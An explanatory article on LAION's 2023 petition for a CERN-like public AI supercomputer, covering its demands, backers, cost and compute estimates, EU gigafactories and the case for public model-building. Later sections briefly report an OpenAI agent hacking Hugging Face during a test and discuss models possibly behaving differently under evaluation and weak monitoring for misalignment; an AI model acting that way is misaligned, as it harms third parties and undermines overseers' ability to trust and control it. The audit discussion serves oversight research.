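# LAION's 2023 petition for a CERN-like open-source AI research facility

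## What the petition asked for, who wrote it and who backed it

On 29 March 2023 the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION), a German non-profit association, opened an online petition for a public artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. LAION asked the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to build a very large supercomputer together, much as European states had jointly set up CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Researchers would use the machine to develop models comparable to GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, and would publish them for anyone to use and alter. "CERN for AI" is the usual name for any plan of this kind.

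GPT-4 is a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Training produces a long list of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run and change the model. Training also requires a great many accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that suit this kind of arithmetic. Mehdi Cherti, a founding member of LAION, said in Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023) that even a comparatively small training run quickly needs 300,000 GPU hours, or more than 34 years on a single chip. A frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, needs far more, and in 2023 only a few companies could afford to train one.

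### LAION and the four authors

Christoph Schuhmann teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg. Early in 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, and Schuhmann began asking in online chat groups what it would take to build an open copy. He told devmio, a platform for software developers, that what was missing was data. Common Crawl, a US non-profit, publishes copies of the web's underlying code, and Schuhmann wrote a script to extract image addresses from it, along with the captions site owners had attached. Volunteers ran the pairs through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match, and discarded the poor matches. A helper who turned out to be 15 wrote the server that distributed the work. After three months the group had 413 million pairs.

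They set up the association in the summer of 2021, according to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*. Their next dataset, LAION-5B, contained 5.8 billion pairs of captions and image links, but not the images themselves. LAION became well known when Stability AI, a London start-up, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on the dataset. LAION later announced a safety review of the dataset on its blog, *Ideas & discussion*, after press reports on findings from Stanford University. The team worked unpaid. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave some money, and Stability AI let LAION use idle chips in its cluster. Two firms with a commercial interest in open models had therefore helped to keep the association going before it wrote its petition.

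Schuhmann, Huu Nguyen, Robert Kaczmarczyk and Jenia Jitsev signed the text as authors, along with "the LAION community". Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, heads a laboratory at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and knew the capabilities and limits of a publicly funded machine from daily work. Kaczmarczyk, who has a background in epidemiological research, looks after community, medical and operational matters, according to LAION's *The network*. Nguyen is a former partner in a large law firm who co-founded Ontocord, a start-up for responsible AI, according to a biography from PLI, a US provider of legal training. Falling Walls' *Science Breakthrough* (2023) lists Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and Jitsev, but not Nguyen, among the seven founding members.

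Before the petition, Schuhmann had already suggested in the devmio interview that politicians and donors build "something similar to a CERN for AI". Under his proposal, any company or university could use the facility's machine, provided that experts and people from the open-source community first reviewed the project and the users released every paper, dataset and trained model under an open licence.

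### GPT-4 and the pause letter

Two events in March 2023 turned this suggestion into a campaign. The first was OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training method and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI did commit to independent audits and planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it. A fuller form of that offer is structured access, under which chosen researchers or auditors get controlled use of a model whose weights stay private. Everyone else used GPT-4 through an API, which passes queries to a model on its owner's machines.

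For Jitsev the trouble with such secrecy was scientific. Outsiders could not reproduce the companies' results, and so could not tell whether the reported abilities were real or which data had gone into the model. Schuhmann put it in terms of power. Silke Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, an article for the German technology site heise, reported his view that it would be risky for humanity to depend on a few companies' opaque products through a single API. Hahn also gave a reason for haste. Anthropic, another US developer, expected the lead of the best-funded companies to become unassailable from 2025 or 2026, and according to leaked business papers it was planning a model of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers measure the size of a training run by the number of them.)

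The second event was an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to agree on shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. LAION opened its petition the same day.

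LAION shared some aims with the pause letter's signatories. The signatories did not want to stop AI research in general, and their demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". LAION also wanted public money for safety research, but it rejected the pause, arguing that companies and states would carry on in secret while public researchers fell behind.

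### The demands

LAION published its text twice on the same day. Supporters signed the version in openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), on a German petition platform, while Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, put a slightly different one on LAION's own site. The demands are the same in both:

- an international research facility, comparable to CERN in scale and impact, at public expense;
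- at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators, either GPUs or ASICs (chips with a design for one narrow purpose), in "a diverse array of machines";
- operation by experts from machine learning and supercomputing research, and oversight by democratically elected institutions of the participating countries;
- open-source models at the level of GPT-4, which would also handle audio, video and program code;
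- access for researchers to the training data;
- safety laboratories with "well-defined security levels", on the pattern of biological laboratories, where leading experts would do high-risk work under democratic regulation, design countermeasures to harms that a broad scientific consensus foresees, and share their results with the public.

LAION uses "open source" to mean a model released with its weights, training code and training data. Many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but keep the training data private. LAION wanted the data released too, because researchers who can only query or run a model cannot find out precisely what data it was trained on. Small companies and public offices could adapt an open-source model to their own purposes without handing their data to a supplier.

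The petition gives no budget, site or timetable. It also does not specify which data the models would learn from. A visitor to the petition's debate page on openPetition called that omission "quite disturbing", since the public might end up paying for a model that others could use against its interests. Several other visitors accused LAION of building on artists' work without their consent. The safety laboratories' findings were to be public, but the petition does not say whether the duty to publish or the security level would take precedence if a model turned out to be dangerous inside one of them.

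Schuhmann gave more detail a month later in an interview with Smith (2023), *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*. He described a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from medium-sized businesses. Politicians and scientists would elect it, "without years of bureaucracy", and it would decide quickly who got computing time, provided that applicants passed "basic security checks". This is weaker democratic control than the petition's wording suggests, because parliaments would help choose the board but researchers and business people would run the machine from day to day.

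### Two versions of the text

The versions differ mostly in tone, especially in the passage on the pause. On openPetition, slowing down AI research is "a misguided approach that might be detrimental" to both safety and progress. On LAION's site it is "understandable but untenable" and "will be detrimental". The site's wording is more sympathetic to people who wanted a pause, but it presents the harm as certain. The openPetition version, which people signed, also warns that "potentially malicious corporate or state actors" could advance in secret. The version on LAION's site doesn't call these actors malicious, and it says that they will do so.

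The signed text also names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as holders of a "technological monopoly", whereas Schuhmann and colleagues wrote only of large corporations in AI research and added "other willing countries" to the five addressees. The one substantive difference is a short summary at the top of the openPetition version, which makes clear that the facility is meant to train foundation models. In the body of both versions, researchers are to "access and refine" models such as GPT-4, which they could hardly do with a model that OpenAI kept to itself. Hahn clarifies that LAION wanted researchers to build open models as large and capable as GPT-4, and to do so soon.

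### The backers

Hahn named nine prominent supporters. Four of them also signed a letter that LAION sent to the European Parliament a month later.

| Supporter of the petition | Position | Home of the institution | Also backed the April letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | head of the AI laboratory IDSIA | Switzerland | yes |
| Kristian Kersting | professor in Darmstadt, co-director of hessian.AI | Germany | yes |
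| Robin Rombach | main author of Stable Diffusion, doctoral candidate in Munich | Germany | yes |
| David Ha | head of strategy, Stability AI | United Kingdom | no |
| Irina Rish | professor in Montréal | Canada | yes |
| Thomas Wolf | co-founder of Hugging Face | United States | no |
| Surya Ganguli | theoretical physicist, Stanford | United States | no |
| Konrad Koerding | University of Pennsylvania | United States | no |
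| Joscha Bach | AI researcher, Intel | United States | no |

Four of the nine worked at European institutions, but only Kersting and Rombach worked in the European Union. More were European by origin, since Wolf is French and Bach and Koerding are German. Some of the nine had ties to LAION: Rish and Rombach are members, and Ha and Wolf came from the two companies that supported it. Stability AI was divided over the pause. Ha backed LAION, while the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, signed the pause letter.

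LAION also wrote a letter to the European Parliament, which is easy to confuse with the petition and has a more impressive list of supporters. LAION sent it to about nine members of the Parliament on 28 April 2023, according to Hahn in *Top researchers on the AI Act*. The Parliament was then amending the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION asked for rules that open-source developers could reasonably comply with, obligations in proportion to a model's actual risk, and large public supercomputers for AI research in Europe.

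The supporters included ELLIS, a network of European AI laboratories, and the KI-Bundesverband, an association of more than 400 German AI companies. The 27 individuals included Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and Sepp Hochreiter of Linz, who invented an influential type of neural network with Schmidhuber. All but two of the 27 worked wholly or partly in Europe.

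These names show that much of Europe's research establishment wanted public computing power, but they are weak evidence of support for the petition. The April letter doesn't specify a number of chips or mention CERN, and its third request is for facilities that the EU would set up by itself. It also proposes more cautious safety testing, with the highest-risk systems confined to a "sandbox", a closed test environment with strong security controls. A researcher could sign the letter and still oppose building a single machine with 100,000 accelerators.

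Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure in Europe, endorsed the petition itself. In Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Alek Tarkowski argued that states should not only regulate, and perhaps curb, what companies build, but also fund alternatives that serve the public interest. Tarkowski considered the plan democratic both because elected institutions would supervise the models' development and because everybody could use the result.

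He also addressed the objection that openness and responsible use are incompatible, which was OpenAI's stated reason for abandoning its early commitment to open source. He answered that elected institutions would ensure responsible use. That is plausible for decisions about what to train and when to release it, but he did not explain how those institutions would control a model once thousands of people had downloaded it.

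### Signatures and delivery

The petition closed on 28 June 2023 with 3,627 signatures, a little over a third of the 10,000 that The Decoder had reported as the goal. More than 2,000 people, most of them from the United States and Germany, signed within the first month, and signing slowed after that. The pause letter has 31,810 signatures, but it stayed open long after LAION's petition closed.

Even some critics of the petition's text wanted the facility. One commenter under the petition, who signed as Thomas Dietterich of Oregon, agreed that the world needs it. A well-known machine-learning researcher has that name, but anyone could have typed it. The commenter complained that LAION was overselling large language models, said their lack of truthfulness made them unfit for most applications, and wanted a greater diversity of approaches.

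It is unclear whether LAION ever delivered the signatures. The status line on openPetition reads, in the site's English wording, "Petitioner did not submit the petition," but the progress bar just below it shows the petition as submitted on 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection closed. The status line may be only a default. Under an unrelated German petition, *Legalization of motor bikes driving through traffic jams*, openPetition's operators explained that they assume non-delivery when a petitioner posts no news and leaves the status unchanged for 12 months after the collection ends. The date seems less likely to be automatic, because another petition with the same status line, *#StopDahlak* (2021), has no date for the submission step. Perhaps someone at LAION entered the date of a real or planned handover and never returned to the page, but neither entry identifies a government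 or an office that received anything.

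## The proposed facility: 100,000 chips in one place, run like CERN

LAION wanted a single large machine because chips training a model together have to exchange data at every step. Each group of chips runs the model on its own portion of the data and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then combine these corrections, update the weights and begin the next step together. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so neighbouring chips also exchange intermediate results within each step. A run has many steps, and the slowest connection limits the speed of each one.

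### The argument for one site

Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, told Hahn that the bottleneck is the speed and delay of the links between computers. Inside a good supercomputer, a signal takes about 100 nanoseconds per hop. Light takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel 500 kilometres through glass fibre, which is 25,000 times as long, and better equipment can't remove that delay. Estimates from 2023 suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for several weeks on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Jitsev thought the same run would take at least ten times as long on five separate machines with 5,000 A100s each.

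Hahn pointed out that OpenAI had used Microsoft's cloud, whose data centres are in many places. Jitsev answered that the chips for the training run must have been in one centre with a fast local network. But only the hardware had to be in one place. Jitsev's model for this was BigScience, in which research groups from many institutions shared one French supercomputer, Jean Zay, to train the open language model BLOOM.

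Bernhard Schölkopf, the Max Planck director who backed LAION's letter to the European Parliament, agreed that any computing centre needs a "critical mass". But he doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on a common site. He also wanted several clusters the size of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, so that one project could not occupy the only facility for months.

Later work has weakened Jitsev's technical claim. Google reported in December 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres connected by its own fast network. A month earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their updates. They tested it only on models far smaller than GPT-4. Distance still makes training less efficient, but an organisation with good private links can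 now split a frontier run between a few large sites, though spreading it over dozens of small ones is still a poor idea.

### How fast the machine would have been

The length of a training run is its total number of FLOPs divided by the machine's useful speed. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion FLOPs per second in the number format usual for training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that. For 100,000 chips this gives

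100,000 × 312 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs per second.

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 design for a European laboratory by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts GPT-4's undisclosed training compute at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. Other outside estimates are about twice as high. The table shows how long training would take under each estimate, including on the H100, Nvidia's newer chip in 2023, with a peak of about 989 trillion FLOPs per second.

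| Machine | Useful FLOPs per second | Run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs | Run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUWELS, about 4,000 A100s | 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 232 days | 464 days |
| Leonardo, 13,824 A100s | 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 67 days | 134 days |
| GPT-4's presumed machine, 25,000 A100s | 3.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 days | 74 days |
| LAION's proposal with A100s | 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 9 days | 19 days |
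| LAION's proposal with H100s | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3 days | 6 days |

These are best cases, because chips fail during long runs, 40% is hard to sustain on a very large machine, and developers use a lot of computing power on trial runs before the main one.

LAION had good reason to ask for a larger machine than JUWELS, the Jülich supercomputer on which it trained OpenCLIP, its open counterpart to OpenAI's CLIP. Even with exclusive use of JUWELS, which no research group gets, one training run the size of GPT-4's would have taken between eight and fifteen months.

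LAION asked for 100,000 chips, four times as many as OpenAI had presumably used. Jitsev wanted several groups to be able to run large experiments at once, and Schuhmann told Hahn that 25,000 GPUs would be too few to stay at the forefront in the coming years. A machine of that size would also have addressed Schölkopf's worry that one project would block everyone else.

Schölkopf's alternative looks better in the table than one might expect. A single cluster like Leonardo could have trained a model of GPT-4's size in two to four and a half months, and several such clusters could have trained separate models at the same time without exchanging data. Jitsev's argument counts against splitting one training run between distant machines, but not against owning several machines, as long as each is big enough for the largest planned run. However, the next generation of models would soon be too large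 for a cluster of Leonardo's size.

### Cost and power

Schuhmann gave three different cost estimates. He told Smith that governments would have to invest $1 billion to $5 billion. A slide in his *Democratizing AI through community organizing* gives a price of about $5 billion for 100,000 GPUs. But he told Hahn that a machine with 25,000 GPUs would cost around €2 billion, and at that rate LAION's 100,000 would cost €8 billion. These estimates range from $10,000 to €80,000 per chip.

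Later estimates favour the middle of this range:

- Juijn and colleagues budgeted €24.5 billion for chips, network and buildings for 200,000 "superchips", each of which contains two accelerators. That is about €61,000 per accelerator, or €6.1 billion for 100,000.
- The European Commission expects each of its planned "gigafactories", which are of similar size, to need at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).
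- Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks computing power, estimates $58 billion for a private site with the capacity of 1.8 million H100s, or about $3.2 billion per 100,000.

These estimates are for newer chips than LAION could have bought in 2023, so they are only a rough check. Still, $5 billion was a fair guess at the construction cost, and $1 billion was much too low. Staff, energy and other running costs are extra. Juijn and colleagues budget €7 billion for them over three years, more than a quarter of what they budget for construction.

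Electricity would have been a smaller expense. Nvidia rates its eight-chip servers at up to 6.5 kilowatts with A100s and 10.2 with H100s, so 100,000 chips would draw roughly 80 or 130 megawatts before cooling. At the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Juijn and colleagues assume, 130 megawatts around the clock would cost about €80 million a year. Finding a place with that much spare power would be harder than paying for it. The researchers Hahn interviewed wanted a cool location with available energy, and mentioned that the translation company DeepL had gone to Iceland.

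### How far the comparison with CERN holds

Others had proposed a CERN for AI before LAION. The US cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for one in 2017, and CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, took up the idea in 2018. CERN is an attractive precedent because European governments pooled their money for equipment that none of them wanted to pay for alone, and physicists from hundreds of universities now use it.

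CERN's way of sharing equipment carries over to AI. As Hahn reports the comparison, the partners buy and run one expensive machine together, and research groups apply for time on it. But AI equipment becomes outdated much faster. CERN's main collider started up in 2008, and physicists plan to use it into the 2040s. An AI supercomputer falls behind within a few years, so the members would have to raise several billion repeatedly. Neither LAION's petition nor Schuhmann's estimates allow for this recurring expense.

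CERN also rests on a treaty. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and each member state has one vote on its council. The petition doesn't propose a treaty or any other legal form. LAION also addressed the United States, which is not a member of CERN and is home to the companies whose dominance the laboratory was meant to reduce. ELLIS, the network of laboratories that Schölkopf chairs, preferred the European Molecular Biology Laboratory as the model for a "multicenter AI lighthouse".

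Speed is a harder problem. CERN's collider first ran 14 years after the council approved it in 1994. That delay was tolerable because nobody else was about to find the Higgs boson, but Schuhmann said that governments would "need to act quickly" for an AI supercomputer to be worthwhile. He therefore proposed a board that would allot computing time quickly. This would fit the petition's elected oversight if parliaments set the rules and the board only applied them. But LAION never said which body would decide when to replace the chips and whether to release a risky model.

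The comparison with CERN is weakest on the commercial value of results. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to publish its findings, which members accept easily because particle physics has few immediate buyers. A model of GPT-4's class has many, including armed forces, so each member government would have reason to steer projects towards its own industry or hold results back. On the slide with the $5 billion figure, Schuhmann also said the EU should provide the machine to companies and researchers like roads, electricity and water. That comparison suits commercial users better, but it describes a utility that serves everyone, whereas CERN selects experiments on scientific merit.

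### A more detailed design

The plan by Juijn and colleagues at the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, fills many of the gaps in LAION's. It came out after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used her 2024 programme to propose a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN. The plan calls for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, or 400,000 accelerators, with a power demand of 470 megawatts, and would cost €30–35 billion over three years.

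Their position on sites was between Jitsev's and Schölkopf's. They argued that spreading the chips over all participating countries would be politically tempting but would waste public money, because the chips could not exchange data fast enough. They allowed between one and five campuses with fast links. Even with five, each would have 40,000 superchips, enough to train models as large as those then in development at the leading companies.

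The proposals also differ in purpose. LAION wanted to reproduce GPT-4 openly and soon. Juijn and colleagues thought it a mistake to compete with US companies by using the same methods, and proposed three to ten parallel research programmes on neglected ways of making AI trustworthy. Large models would be a means to that end. If the research failed, they suggested, the institution could rent out the machines.

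A second report, International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, appeared early in 2025 and deals with the institution:

- **Legal form.** The laboratory would be a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's main treaty on how the Union works. This is a body that the EU can create under existing law, which avoids the wait for a new treaty.
- **Members.** The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area states, along with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The US is missing. Later entrants could become partial members without a vote or access to sensitive work.
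- **Control.** Representatives of the member states would decide strategy and high-stakes matters, with advice from two independent expert boards. The laboratory's leaders would run it from day to day, much as at the European Space Agency.
- **Release.** The laboratory would publish its early models openly. If later ones became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to qualified firms, and it would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and sell only their output.

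This is a good answer to the questions about control that LAION left unanswered. But it gives up some of the openness that was the petition's purpose, because the laboratory would publish less as its models improved. The higher budget also makes agreement harder, since governments that had not found €5 billion for a shared machine would have to find six times as much.

### What Europe has built and planned

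Jülich, where Jitsev works, now has a much larger public machine, JUPITER. It is one of Europe's first two exascale systems, supercomputers that can perform at least 10<sup>18</sup> precise arithmetic operations per second, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). (EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers.) JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Together they are about three quarters as fast as 100,000 A100s. By the same arithmetic as above, JUPITER could finish a run of GPT-4's size in 12 to 24 days if it did nothing else. In raw computing power, Europe has come close to the more modest reading of LAION's request, though researchers from every field of science share the machine.

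The EU plans to go further, and in July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) gave their size as at least 100,000 chips each, the number LAION proposed, but the tender doesn't require that many at every site. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four medium sites with at least 75,000 chips and three large ones with at least 100,000. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives ranges of 25,000 to 75,000 and 40,000 to 100,000.

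The figures probably differ because the gigafactories are to be built in two phases. According to Agence Europe, a site needs only about 25,000 processors in the first phase, as many as Europe's most powerful existing AI centre. If the lower figures are for the first phase and the higher ones for the second, no gigafactory has to open with the 100,000 chips LAION proposed, and only three have to reach that number.

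Schölkopf's forecast has held up well. The EU got past the dispute over location by planning several sites instead of one. EuroHPC expects the seven sites to be in at least seven member states, and a single gigafactory may itself span several locations or cross a border. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

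Unlike LAION's proposed facility, the gigafactories will be built and run by consortia led by companies, which public bodies will support by buying computing time in advance. EuroHPC JU promises access for researchers, public offices and businesses, especially small ones. Its announcement includes no requirement to publish the resulting models and no common research programme. The gigafactories are therefore much closer to Schuhmann's analogy of roads and water pipes, though privately owned, than to CERN.

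The funding is also uncertain. In November 2026, von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories and around €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). About €20 billion of that is to come from private investors. According to Open Future, the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion of the public share by the summer, an amount member states are expected to match. The rest of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that a dispute between member states over that budget was holding up the plan.

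The Commission moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). In mid-November, Nokia and four other firms announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). EuroHPC plans to choose the winners early in 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months, more than five years after LAION's petition.

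### What 100,000 chips amount to now

In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world, Elon Musk's Colossus 1, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. LAION's machine would have matched it if the five governments had built theirs with H100s in a year and a half. The computing power of the largest data centre has since doubled about every seven months, and Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. LAION's machine would have between a ninth and an eleventh of the computing power of today's leading sites if built with H100s, and about a thirty-fifth of Colossus 2's if built with A100s.

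LAION's 130 megawatts would be about an eighth of the power capacity of the top site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

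A gigafactory with 100,000 chips will have more computing power than these comparisons suggest, because newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200, the accelerator in the GB200, does more than twice the arithmetic of an H100. If all seven sites reached the tender's full size with chips of that speed, their 600,000 accelerators would match about 1.4 million H100s. That is somewhat more than Colossus 2 alone was due to have in mid-2026. Epoch AI expects a single Meta site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, before most of the gigafactories are likely to open.

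## The argument that public bodies should build advanced models, not only regulate them

Although LAION's petition does not mention audits, it can fairly be read as arguing that public bodies should build models, not only audit them. Nearly everything LAION wanted governments to fund serves to train public models or to study them, and it did not request inspectors for GPT-4. The petition does not offer public models as a substitute for oversight. Elected institutions would supervise the facility, and democratic regulation would cover the high-risk work in its safety laboratories.

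Public bodies can do four jobs in AI. They can regulate companies by writing rules and punishing breaches. They can audit companies' models and safety practices, or appoint others to do so. They can fund safety research on models that companies have already released. They can also train frontier models themselves, which costs far more than the other three jobs and is the only one that needs a machine as large as LAION proposed.

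Plans for a CERN for AI also differ in purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways governments could use computing power to influence what developers build, including favouring beneficial kinds of AI, spreading development across and within countries, changing the overall pace of progress, and collaborating on a joint "megaproject". A megaproject can serve any of the other aims. LAION wanted one to spread development beyond a few companies, and Juijn and colleagues mainly to support neglected research on trustworthy AI. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a third kind, a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would have served to slow the field down, which LAION opposed.

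LAION never set out its case for public training as a formal argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. A few companies should not control the most capable models.
2. Outsiders cannot properly check a model that they reach only through an API.
3. Nobody can enforce a slowdown, and trying to would drive the work out of sight.
4. A public laboratory can reach the frontier.

### Who controls the models

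Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, told Hahn that private companies, mostly American and Chinese, do a disproportionate share of AI research, so a few managers and billionaires shape everyone's future without public debate or legitimacy. He thought it was pointless for the pause letter's signatories to worry about losing control to algorithms. Algorithms have no intentions and no instinct for power, he said, but their makers "have these in abundance."

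Grunwald's remark about algorithms is less convincing now. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during a test and surprised officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The company was hacked whether or not the agent had intentions in Grunwald's sense. His point about the makers has held up better, since it doesn't depend on the algorithms being harmless. As Hahn noted, a provider can change a model's behaviour without telling customers.

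Companies that release model weights can stop doing so. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that LAION's Jenia Jitsev co-wrote, cites reports that Meta is turning to closed models after LLaMA 4. It also mentions that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026.

One objection is that a state laboratory concentrates power too. Governments with 100,000 chips and a strong model could use them for surveillance, propaganda or weapons, and Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through computing power. LAION relied on elected oversight and open release as safeguards. Open release helps because no government can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But it doesn't spread decisions about what to train and who gets the chips, which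 Schuhmann would have left to a small board. Nor does it help if the laboratory keeps its most dangerous models to itself, as the International Center for Future Generations proposed in 2025.

A public laboratory working alongside the companies would add a developer under different control, which would reduce the world's dependence on the others. If it replaced them, it would have a monopoly and need much stronger safeguards than LAION ever described.

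### What outsiders can check

LAION's complaint about APIs is still accurate. Companies that open an API to outside evaluators sometimes add credits worth $1,000 or more, as the EU's code of practice for AI developers encourages. But Tan and colleagues point out that the company can watch what the evaluators do and revoke their access. Evaluators often cannot tell which version of a model they are testing, whether customers get the same one, or whether its safety behaviour differs between evaluation and ordinary use.

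METR (2026), a US group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API in June, with a little extra information from the company. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. The main obstacle was that METR had run out of sufficiently hard tasks, and having the weights would not have fixed that.

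Auditors now get more than API access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Later that year METR reviewed two sections of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers don't want, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged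 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This supports LAION's premise that access matters, but not its remedy. The revealing material was a company's private record of its own monitoring, and Europe would not have learned anything about that record by training its own open models.

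METR had far more data for its second review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, though METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. In October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

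All of this depends on a company's consent, but European law has begun to change that. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). These powers may not cover the testing of unreleased models, which some lawyers argue falls under an exemption for research, The Next Web reported in October. The agent that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

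A state that wants to see inside private models can therefore demand access, which is cheaper and more direct than building its own. The weakness of audits is a better reason for public bodies to train models. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Full access to a model is of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know how to test for this danger. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

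A public model could help to develop such methods. Researchers who control the whole training process can deliberately plant a flaw and see which tests find it, or change the data and retrain the model. What they learn about methods would carry over to private models, at least if the public model were nearly as capable, but specific facts about the public model would not. LAION's researchers compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a replica built to help explain it, and found that the two families of models improved differently with size despite having the same architecture. They attributed this to the training data, which OpenAI had never released.

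Some of this research doesn't require a public frontier model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US facility, already lets researchers experiment on the internals of open-weight models that they could not afford to run themselves. But it can't give them the training data, and it depends on companies continuing to release capable models.

### Whether anyone can enforce a slowdown

Schuhmann told Smith that legislating for a slowdown was "a lost battle because models will get more powerful anyway". He argued that both a slowdown and checks on research would be hard to enforce, and that companies like OpenAI would continue their research even if they could not release the result as a new model.

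Sastry and colleagues provide the best arguments for the other side, although they did not write to defend a pause and disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, had signed the pause letter. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in big data centres that use a lot of power. Governments can detect these sites and measure their computing power. For example, nobody could secretly build the 130-megawatt facility that LAION proposed. Governments can also deny chips to particular users, because a few firms dominate key steps in making them.

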